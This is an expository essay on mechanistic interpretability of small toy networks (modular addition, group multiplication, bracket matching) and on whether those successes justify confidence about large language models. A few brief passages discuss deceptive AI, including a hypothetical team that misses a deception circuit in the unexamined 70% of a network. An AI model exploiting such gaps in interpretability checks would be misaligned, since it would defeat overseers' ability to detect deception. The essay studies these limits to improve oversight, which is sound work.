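Modular addition is a good test of this argument because the program is so short. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. Someone who took this program as a hypothesis about the network would look for one part that holds the ordinary total and another that detects when it passes 112. The rotation method needs neither, because moving around a circle both adds the numbers and wraps the total. The hypothesis taken from the program was wrong, and Nanda did not have the right one when he started. He told AXRP that he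 stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account. When Filan remarked that the method seems natural once you see it, Nanda agreed but insisted that it had not been obvious beforehand.

Group operations are an even clearer case. The rule for combining two reorderings is simply to do one and then the other. But to explain how a network might do it, Nanda needed help from two people he met at a party, who suggested representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups using matrices. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier description of the algorithm they arrived at. A few months later, Nanda told The Inside View that newer research suggested they might have got the algorithm wrong, though he had not yet studied the rebuttal.

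Casper's argument works best for the bracket network. A programmer would go through the string and keep track of how many brackets are open. The string is balanced if the count never goes negative and ends at zero, so "(())" passes, while "())(" fails even though it has two brackets of each kind. Redwood's researchers concluded that the network does something close to this, but reads from right to left and tracks the proportion of open brackets instead of the count. It also combines the check for equal numbers with a check that the first bracket is an opening one.

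In that case the programmer's solution was nearly right. The researchers tested a version of their explanation that left out the check on the first bracket, and it scored 88% on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the intact network gets 100%. Including the check raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that the 88% score alone would not have made it clear that the explanation needed improving. A ready-made hypothesis can save an analyst time, but it can also lead them to stop too early.

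Casper was therefore wrong that hypotheses about these networks were trivial to come up with, at least for modular addition and group operations, but a weaker version of his argument still holds. Nanda advised people who attempt such problems to imagine designing the weights by hand, which he said is quite different from writing code. This is useful for addition because the designer knows exactly what the network has to do. Mathematicians have also studied addition and groups for a long time, so someone with a mathematics degree, like Nanda, can recognise a valid method when the weights show signs of one. Nanda mentioned that a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had independently come up with the same algorithm, by which he meant that the discovery did not take a unique insight. If the other researcher found it just by thinking about how a network could add, that supports Casper,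 because it would mean that knowing the task was enough.

Researchers sometimes have this advantage with large networks too. Language models also do things that people can write programs for, such as arithmetic, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had recorded a long session on how GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, does it. An analyst studying that behaviour also knows the rule, although the network does a great deal else at the same time. Casper's argument applies in full to the behaviours he cares most about, the failures of advanced systems that nobody has a rule for. Studying those failures means working out what an unfamiliar piece of a network is for, and toy tasks have given researchers much less practice at that than at recognising an unfamiliar method when they already know its purpose.

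### Attempts that nobody wrote up

Casper's suspicion of p-hacking was about attempts missing from the papers, and he had no evidence that any particular team had hidden failures. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many toy networks researchers have tried and failed to explain.

Some failed attempts to explain toy models have probably gone unpublished. Nanda needed about three weeks to succeed, and someone who gives up after three weeks has lost little and has little to publish. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the network has no tidy explanation or only that somebody more skilled should look again. Nanda complained that papers are polished final products that hide how research gets done, and he posted recordings of himself working on problems partly for that reason.

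The published record contains some signs of selection. In the original blog post, Nanda trained networks on several tasks besides modular addition, including adding five-digit numbers and completing repeated sequences, and showed that they also grokked when he limited the training data. He fully explained the weights only for modular addition. He used the other networks to test a general claim about when grokking happens, so the missing explanations don't show that he tried and failed. But he then included five-digit addition among the harder problems on his list of open problems. A reader who saw only the finished explanation would not know that he had also trained a network that was harder to explain and left it for others.

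Work can also stay unpublished for reasons other than failure. Redwood's researchers considered their first analysis of the bracket network a success, but outsiders heard about it only when it became useful for demonstrating causal scrubbing. A lack of published work is therefore weak evidence for or against failure.

The problem is smaller when outsiders choose the tasks, which was partly the case for modular addition. Power and colleagues had assembled their set of operations to study how networks generalise, not to make the networks easy to interpret. Nanda could still choose among those operations, but he could not search all possible tasks for one with a neat answer. His method also covered modular subtraction, multiplication and division. It did not cover the reorderings, and the attempt to explain them led to the work by Chughtai and colleagues. This is a better record than one would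 expect if modular addition had been one lucky success among many failures.

A count of failed attempts would miss the tasks that people never tried because they looked too hard, and most of the selection probably happens there. Nanda's list makes part of this selection visible because he graded the problems by difficulty before most people had worked on them. He also linked the list to a public spreadsheet where people could sign up for a problem and see existing work on it. Someone could compare the sign-ups with the later results for each grade. If most of the A problems led to a published explanation and hardly any of the C problems did, that would give a rough idea of how much a task's difficulty affects whether anyone hears about it. The comparison would miss everyone who worked on a problem without signing up.

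## Whether solved toys justify confidence about large networks

If researchers pick a toy task partly because they expect to solve it, their success is not very surprising. How much it should raise confidence about large networks depends on how likely the success was anyway and on how much small and large networks have in common. Whether people became more confident than the success justified is a separate question, to be judged from what they wrote and said.

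### How much a success should change someone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people will be able to understand large networks, then hears that a team has fully explained a toy model. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, her new estimate depends on how likely the team was to succeed if people will be able to understand large networks, and how likely it was to succeed if they won't.

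If the team picked its task because it looked solvable, both chances are high. Say they are 0.98 and 0.95. Her new probability is

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

so the news moves her by about one percentage point. If the team did not pick the task for its solvability, the chances might be 0.8 and 0.4, and the same calculation takes her to about 67%.

| Task | Chance of success if people can understand large networks | Chance of success if they can't | Her belief after a success | Her belief after a failure |
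|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked because it looked solvable | 0.98 | 0.95 | 51% | 29% |
| Not picked for solvability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why failing an easy task would be alarming even though passing it means very little.

Easy successes also raise her confidence slowly. Ten would bring it to about 58%, whereas two successes on tasks of the other kind would bring it to 80%. Even 58% is too high if the ten studies used nearly identical networks, because the calculation assumes that the successes are independent.

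Unreported failures weaken the evidence further. Suppose a team has a 0.8 chance of solving each toy task if people can understand large networks and a 0.4 chance if they can't, but it tries ten tasks and publishes only one success. Even if nobody can understand large networks, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The team was almost certain to have a success to publish either way, so a reader who knew this and started at 50% confidence that people can understand large networks would stay at about 50%.

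A success is stronger evidence when the researchers ran a real risk of failing. Choosing tasks at random is one way to create that risk. If researchers listed 1,000 behaviours of a large network, picked ten at random and explained eight, they would have some evidence about whether they could explain the other 990. Researchers did not choose modular addition at random, so explaining it is weaker evidence about other tasks.

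Researchers can also test a general theory of how networks work by writing down what it predicts about a toy model before examining the model. Nanda made no such prediction for modular addition. His team used ablations to test his explanation once he had it, but the result did not test a general theory.

Chughtai and colleagues took more of a risk by testing other mathematical groups. They pointed out that the progress measures for grokking might work on only one task, tried them on a network that combines reorderings of five objects, and found the same three stages of training. They also expected networks to prefer simple building blocks to complicated ones, but found at most a tendency to do so. Because these tests could have proved them wrong, the results that matched their expectations are more believable.

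The first solved toy gave some evidence that large networks can be understood, even if its task was easy. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that when he entered the field, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Someone who took this seriously might have given a 20% chance that people can understand no trained network, 40% that they can understand only small ones, and 40% that they can understand large ones too. One fully explained toy rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 50% each. That person is right to be more hopeful about large networks, but another solved toy should not make them more hopeful still, because they would expect it whether or not people can understand large networks.

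### Universality as the missing premise

To learn more than this from toy models, a researcher needs a reason to think that large networks work the way small ones do. The usual candidate is universality, a hypothesis that Chughtai and colleagues tested using group operations. In an appendix, they wrote that without it, the field "may be wasting substantial effort" on small or single models. More than two years later, *Unboxing the Black Box* still qualified universality with "if true" when it raised the possibility of applying knowledge from toy models to large ones.

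Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Under the strong form, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under the weak form, they share underlying principles, but each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

Group operations are a good place to tell the two apart because a network can get the right answer in several ways. In the method that the researchers described, the network turns each element of the group into a matrix, a square grid of numbers, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, which is highest when c is the right answer because the matrices cancel out. In modular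 addition, the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the rotation method.

A representation is a consistent assignment of matrices to a group's elements. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them, just as it can use any selection of frequencies in modular addition. For the group of 120 reorderings of five objects, six basic representations are useful. The simplest uses a single number instead of a matrix, 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It is easy to learn but can only narrow the 120 candidates to 60. The other five use larger matrices, two with four rows, two with five and one with six.

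Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using seven groups, two designs and four random starts for each combination. One design was the transformer from the modular addition study, and the other was a simpler network without attention. They concluded that every network used the matrix method. For each group and design, the representations accounted on average for more than 93% of the variance in the input and output weights, and the networks did badly when the researchers removed the terms that the method relies on. Later studies revised this account of the method, so even the part that the networks seemed to share is now less certain.

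The representations a network learned depended on its random starting weights. The researchers trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects. Most often a network used two representations, typically the even-or-odd one and one of those with four rows, but some networks used more, and none used the one with six rows. The researchers had expected nothing larger than four rows, since four are enough to tell all 120 reorderings apart, yet networks commonly learned representations with five. Networks also learned one of the two four-row representations more often than the other, although the other performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks despite having more weights.

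The network the team had analysed in most detail used only two of the six representations, so anyone who studied only that network would have missed the other four. The researchers considered their results compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. They recommended checking any explanation on many networks and suggested starting with a published set of language models that differ only in their random starts.

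Defenders of toy models need a stronger result than this. Weak universality lets a researcher carry over a general idea, such as looking for matrices, but not a particular circuit. The networks that learned to generalise all used the same method when the team varied the number of neurons from 32 to 256, but this eightfold range covers very little of the distance between small and large networks. Chughtai and colleagues say they did not explore whether their results apply to larger models that do practical tasks.

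Experiments on group operations also cannot settle whether findings from toy models carry over to large language models, because universality is a claim about networks trained on similar tasks, and nobody trains a large language model just to combine permutations. Even if strong universality were true, it would only be a reason to expect a modular addition circuit in a network that has to do something like modular addition.

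The main differences are that a toy model does one task, has little superposition and trains for thousands of passes over a small dataset with strong weight decay, whereas a large language model does many tasks at once and represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of asking a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" probably also makes "basketball" a little more likely by itself. Basketball is also a decent guess because it is a common sport, and the model has to answer in English rather than Chinese. Nanda thinks a full explanation of the answer to even this simple question would have to cover all of these influences.

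### Which parts of a finding might carry over

So far, "the same circuit" has had a loose meaning. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tries to make it precise. Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist, and he starts from how his own field works. Psychologists study a sample of people to learn about a population, and they have had trouble because their samples overrepresent English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability researchers study one network, or a few, and find it hard to say which population these represent. Nobody has clear principles for drawing a representative sample of language models.

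Trott then lists five ways in which a finding about one network might hold for another.

| Type of match | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Functional | The other network has parts that do the same job, wherever they are |
| Developmental | Those parts appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way |
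| Configurational | They correspond to a similar geometric pattern in the weights or activations |

A finding can carry over in some of these ways and not in others. If Chughtai and colleagues correctly described the method used by the networks they studied, those networks match in function. They match only partly in development, because they consistently learned the even-or-odd representation first but did not learn the rest in strict order of size.

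Trott tested the idea on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used 36 language models from the Pythia family, with nine random starts at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 points during each model's training, he ran sentences from ten English stories through the model and measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token.

Strong attention to the preceding token emerged at a very regular time, after about 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variance. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The position of the heads varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes. Someone who had studied the smallest model could therefore have predicted roughly when such a head would appear in the largest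 one, but less easily where.

This is encouraging for people who hope to learn about large models from smaller ones, but Trott chose an easy case. He picked these heads because they are simple and probably very useful for predicting text, so he had reason to expect them in many models. In terms of the earlier calculation, the success was likely either way. He also measured only what the heads attend to, which he says is not enough to establish what they do. His networks are all ordinary language models from one family, trained on the same data, so the result doesn't show that findings from an algorithmic task carry over to ordinary text. GPT-3 is also more than 400 times the size of the largest network he studied.

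Nanda likewise expects some findings to last longer than others. He told 80,000 Hours that models strongly tend to represent concepts as directions among their activations, and he thinks this will remain true as models grow and their designs change. But he would not be surprised if a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers represented deception differently from an ordinary language model. General principles of this kind are the most plausible thing to learn from toy models, but they fall far short of the complete explanations that made the toy models impressive.

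### What researchers said about large networks

The boldest claim about modular addition comes from Nanda and colleagues, who wrote in the abstract published with their ICLR 2023 paper that their result demonstrates that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". Taken literally, this is true if researchers can do it for a single network. But the sentence does not mention size, so a hurried reader could easily take it as a claim about networks in general. Another version of the paper omits the sentence from its abstract, though that may just be the result of editing.

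The paper's closing discussion is much more careful. Nanda and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and pointed out that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits to solve significantly harder tasks. Their progress measures were specific to small networks on one task. They thought that scaling up would probably require automating the analysis and finding measures that do not depend on the task.

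Chughtai and colleagues admitted that they had not tested larger models, but wrote that there was still promise of a "periodic table" of universal features for real tasks. Nanda later reviewed his original blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and wrote that real models are far more complicated and that his team didn't fully understand some details of even the toy model it studied. But he felt great about the field having one detailed and rigorous success, and called it an important proof of concept.

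The best evidence that a toy result made anyone more ambitious about large networks comes from Nanda's recollections. He told 80,000 Hours that the modular addition paper had particularly inspired him. Together with earlier work on image and language models, it made him wonder whether researchers could push this approach until they understood everything important inside a model. By 2025 he thought this ambitious vision had not worked out very well, because large models had turned out to be too complex and messy. He described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

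But ambition does not require confidence. Nanda also recalled thinking that the project had a good chance of failing, but was worth trying because it would matter so much if it got really far. Backing a project with a 10% chance of success makes sense if success would be worth more than ten times the project's cost. Nanda says he went from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium big deal.

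If he remembers correctly, success on a toy model did not make him expect success on large models. But he was speaking after the ambitious approach had disappointed him, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. The hedges in the 2023 paper are better evidence because he and his co-authors wrote them before they knew the outcome.

Readers may have been less careful than the researchers. In the same interview, Nanda said he sometimes met people who believed that interpreting a network would let them be confident it was not deceptive, which led him to write an article arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. These people were clearly overconfident, but Nanda did not say they got the idea from toy models, and they could just as well have got it from work on language models.

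All of this evidence comes from statements by a few people, most of whom wrote the papers in question, and none of it measures how confident anybody was. Measuring a change would require asking the same researchers, before and after a result like modular addition, how likely they thought it was that people would understand a large network by a given date. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of toy models from that of other work. For example, Wang and colleagues published their circuit in GPT-2 small only a few months before the modular addition paper, and that may have done more to raise people's hopes.

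Critics infer that toy models inflated confidence. The inference is reasonable, since a list of complete successes on hand-picked tasks is the sort of thing that misleads people, and Sharkey and colleagues, who work in the field, share the worry. But such statements cannot show how large the effect was, or whether it influenced many people who were deciding what to work on.

Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of the field that false confidence may be the "most insidious risk" that mechanistic interpretability creates for AI safety. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a network's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, although the circuit may be in the other 70%. Anyone who concludes from this report that the network has no such circuit makes the same mistake in reasoning as someone who assumes that a result from a small network holds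 for a large one.

The earlier calculation shows how little such a search should reassure anyone. Suppose the chance that the network contains a deception circuit is 50% to begin with, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. If the circuit exists, the team will still miss it 70% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that it exists is

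0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

so it has fallen by only nine percentage points. If the team examined the 30% that was easiest to understand, and deception is more likely to involve the harder parts, it should fall by even less.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much of the network they examined and with what tools, and to word their conclusions to match. For example, a team might report that it found no deception circuit among the components that scored in the top 10% for influence on the output, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. Under the same rule, Nanda and colleagues would have written in their abstract that it is possible to reverse-engineer small transformers trained on modular addition.

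## How complete the toy explanations were

Even that narrower sentence is true only if Nanda and colleagues fully understood their small transformers. Critics of toy models usually grant that they did. Casper saw little room for doubt about how the modular addition network works, but objected that nobody needed to know. If the explanations had gaps, though, people were too confident even about the easy cases. Several teams have re-examined these networks since 2023, and the original explanations have held up better for some tasks than for others.

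### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They found that some of the models do not use the rotation method, which they named the Clock. They named the alternative the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim.

Both methods start by spacing the numbers around a circle. The Clock then adds two angles, which requires multiplying activations. The Pizza instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which requires only addition. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between any two hours that add up to 4 is on the line from 2 to 8. For hours that add up to 6, it is on the line from 3 to 9. The network can therefore determine the sum from which line the point is on.

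| Hours that add up to 4 | Where the halfway point is | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Towards 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | Towards 2 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | Towards 2 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 5 | At the centre | 0 |
| 10 and 6 | Towards 8 | 0.50 |

To turn this position into scores, the network needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for a candidate c comes out at roughly

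|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first, the distance in the table, is the method's weak point. The hours 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre. The hours 12 and 6 have the same halfway point but a different sum. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the method is still unreliable for pairs that nearly are. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When the researchers left one network with only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

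That network had fixed attention, so its heads could not multiply activations. Zhong and colleagues compared it with a standard transformer. The score of the right answer depended on the difference between a and b in the fixed-attention network, as expected from the Pizza, but not in the standard one. They also checked whether nudging a and nudging b change the scores in the same way, which should happen in the Pizza but generally not in the Clock. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the result was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the standard one.

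When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, although it describes a method the network doesn't use. A 75% fit is therefore poor evidence about which method a network uses. The sum of cosines in Nanda's main network explained 95% of the variance.

The original explanation still holds for Nanda's main network, which had ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a similar network of their own. But their study shows that the explanation does not apply to small transformers in general. When the researchers gradually weakened attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Some networks may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

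Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve. These percentages depend on a strict definition of a circle and on a sample that included many networks with weakened attention, so they don't show how often ordinary transformers use circles. But Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements for future study, so they explained only a minority of the networks they trained, on a task that was already considered solved.

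### Two explanations of the same network

The dispute over group operations is more serious, because it concerns the same kind of network trained the same way. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a network combines two shuffles of five objects by looking up a matrix for each and multiplying the matrices. Their main network had no attention, so its ReLU neurons had to multiply the matrices.

The researchers' evidence looked strong, but they did not show how ReLU neurons would multiply two matrices. The even-or-odd representation and one of the four-row representations together accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers kept only that part of the scores, the loss on unseen examples fell by 70%. They also reported that they could extract the product matrices from the neurons' activations.

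In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also did not find the lookup tables. They argued that the neurons work with cosets, which are sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 1.

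Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles, one after the other, move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the object from place 5 to some place j. The second shuffle moves whatever is in some place k to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 only if j and k are equal. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives one number for j and another for k, and adds them.

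| Place | Number if j is this place | Number if k is this place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when j and k match. A positive total makes the neuron fire, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. The ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Five starting places and five final places give 25 questions about whether a shuffle moves the object from one place to another, and the answers to all of them identify any of the 120 shuffles. Other neurons use different cosets.

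Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 networks, deleting the neurons that were not concentrated in this way did not change accuracy. The researchers then altered the networks to test specific predictions of their explanation.

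| Change to the network | Prediction | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two input tables | It fails | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | It fails | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | It still works | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | It works at least as well | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result is striking because replacing part of a trained network usually harms its performance. It makes sense under the coset explanation, because an absolute value responds to negative totals as well as positive ones, so one neuron can do what would otherwise take two.

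Stander and colleagues could also explain much of the earlier evidence. If a network scores a candidate by how many cosets it shares with the right answer, the scores will correlate with those the matrix method predicts, even if the network never multiplies a matrix. They wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the network, as Chughtai and colleagues had believed before them. They also stressed how hard it had been to become confident, even with a small network, a well-studied task and every possible input available.

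### Turning an explanation into a proof

Both teams had good fits and successful ablations, so more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to settle the matter. Jason Gross and his co-authors proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input. They turn an explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound is valid. If the explanation is wrong or has gaps, the bound still holds but tends to be low.

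An explanation is better if it gives a higher lower bound on accuracy or needs less computation. Both matter, because a program that tries every input finds the exact accuracy without any understanding, and a program that always returns zero is fast but gives a bound that is valid and uninformative.

The researchers tried this on 151 networks that each find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in a list with 40 and 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37.

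There are 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A proof can take much less computation than checking them all because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers in the list can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Proofs that take even less computation use the rest of the explanation, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as equally unimportant and assuming the worst about which of them are in the list.

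| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95.3% bound is impressive because the proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every list. However, the proof uses only part of the explanation. Relying on the rest cuts the computation by another factor of about 16 but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points, and some other versions of the proof establish almost nothing.

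The bound drops because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation implies that the right answer leads by 10 points, and each of four unexplained parts could change that lead by up to 3 points. Their effects might largely cancel and change the lead by only 1 point. But unless someone can show why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a change of 12 points and can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

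This also applies to the modular addition study, which explained some neurons only loosely. Such gaps may barely affect a network's answers but still prevent anyone from proving much about those answers. The explanation of how networks find the maximum of a list is right in outline, since they clearly attend to large numbers and copy them. But the researchers could not find a short proof for the copying step, partly, they think, because they don't know how the weights carry it out.

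### Testing both accounts of the shuffling network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), with Gross as an adviser, applied this test to the dispute over shuffles in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects and tried to turn the coset explanation into a proof, but the lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. The matrix explanation didn't yield a useful bound either, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

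They then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For the four-row representation that networks learn most often, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. The matrix for any shuffle moves these five points onto one another. Each neuron handles one pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

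Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that each neuron's weights come from the matrices of a single representation, and Stander and colleagues had noticed that these weights are nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that weights with both properties must come from points of this kind. The two earlier teams had each described part of the same structure, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

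The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one of the two four-row representations much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set for the rarer one has ten points instead of five, so a complete circuit for it needs at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those with a smaller minimum set.

If a network followed the explanation exactly, its score for a candidate would depend only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so checking one pair of shuffles would be as good as checking all 14,400 pairs. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation, checks it on one pair, and calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.

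The resulting bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair. The time saved is unimportant, but a shortcut that still guarantees nearly all the answers is hard to get from a wrong explanation. For about half of the networks, however, the bound was 0%. The researchers looked at these and found that many departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks.

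A bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues say this about their own treatment of cosets. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the successful predictions were weaker support for cosets than they had seemed.

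For this task, the evidence favours the critics. Two teams in one year believed they had explained the network, and both explanations were incomplete. The claim that the neurons multiply matrices has the least support. Stander and colleagues looked for the multiplication and could not find it, and the structure Wu and colleagues describe does not require it.

Defenders can reply that the corrections came quickly, and came because these were toy models. Stander and colleagues published within a year of the original paper, and Wu and colleagues less than a year after that. Both teams could train a hundred or more copies of the network and test each one on every possible input, which nobody can do with a large language model. The original researchers also welcomed the scrutiny. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear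 of offending him.

The explanation based on matrix multiplication had passed the field's usual tests, and finding out what was wrong with it took unusually favourable conditions. This is a good reason to have toy models, but it does not support trusting explanations of larger networks. Someone who explains part of a language model with the same kinds of evidence could make a similar mistake without anybody noticing.

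### A dead salmon and a random network

Brain imaging has had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with methods that were standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to be related to the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures thousands of small volumes, and if a researcher tests 10,000 of them with a 5% false-positive rate, about 500 will look significant by chance. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

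In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, also predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still carried information about the words in the input. Méloux and colleagues list published cases in which other interpretability methods, including some that search for circuits, also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

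They recommend running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. In their test on probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The best-known toy explanations do fairly well by this standard. Researchers followed the networks through training, which starts from random weights, and an analysis that found structure everywhere would have found it at the start too. In Nanda's main run, the key frequencies played no part for the first 1,400 epochs. In the shuffling networks, the neurons' concentration on cosets was weak early on and rose sharply as the loss on unseen examples approached zero.

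Méloux and colleagues consider the comparison with random weights a very weak test. They think the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. For example, a lamp with two switches might be on when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts whether the lamp is on could check that at least one switch is up but not both. It could instead check whether only the first switch is up or only the second is. Both methods give the same answer in all four cases, so only examining the network's internals can reveal which one it uses.

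Even examining a network's internals may not show which explanation is correct. If a network contains two groups of neurons that can each produce the right answer alone, a researcher can delete either group, see that the other still works, and present the remaining group as the circuit. Earlier in 2025, Méloux and other co-authors had searched toy networks exhaustively for explanations and found several incompatible ones for the same behaviour. This happened both when they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, and when they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that matched. They even found explanations for random networks.

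This is a stronger challenge to the toy explanations than the salmon, because an explanation can pass every available test without being the only one that would. The problem may sometimes be less severe than it looks. In the shuffling networks, much of the apparent conflict between rival explanations arose because each described part of the same structure, though nobody knew this until Wu and colleagues found the rest of it. Méloux and colleagues would give up the search for the one true algorithm and instead treat an explanation as a model that is useful if it predicts how the network will respond to changes. They also want researchers to report how uncertain the explanation is.

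### Very small networks without a full explanation

In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

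Under ARC's demanding definition of understanding, an explanation must make it possible to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on examples. The estimate does not have to be a guaranteed lower bound, as it would in a compact proof, so it can be calculated without assuming the worst about every small error. By ARC's standard, a good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. For a network that is right about 95% of the time, testing 10,000 random inputs gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

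A full understanding also has to pass a test that ARC calls surprise accounting. Finding out that a weight is positive when it could equally well have been negative carries one bit of surprise, like seeing a coin land heads. The researcher adds up the surprise from every such fact that the explanation relies on, plus any that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. This limit prevents someone from passing off a long list of the network's properties as an explanation.

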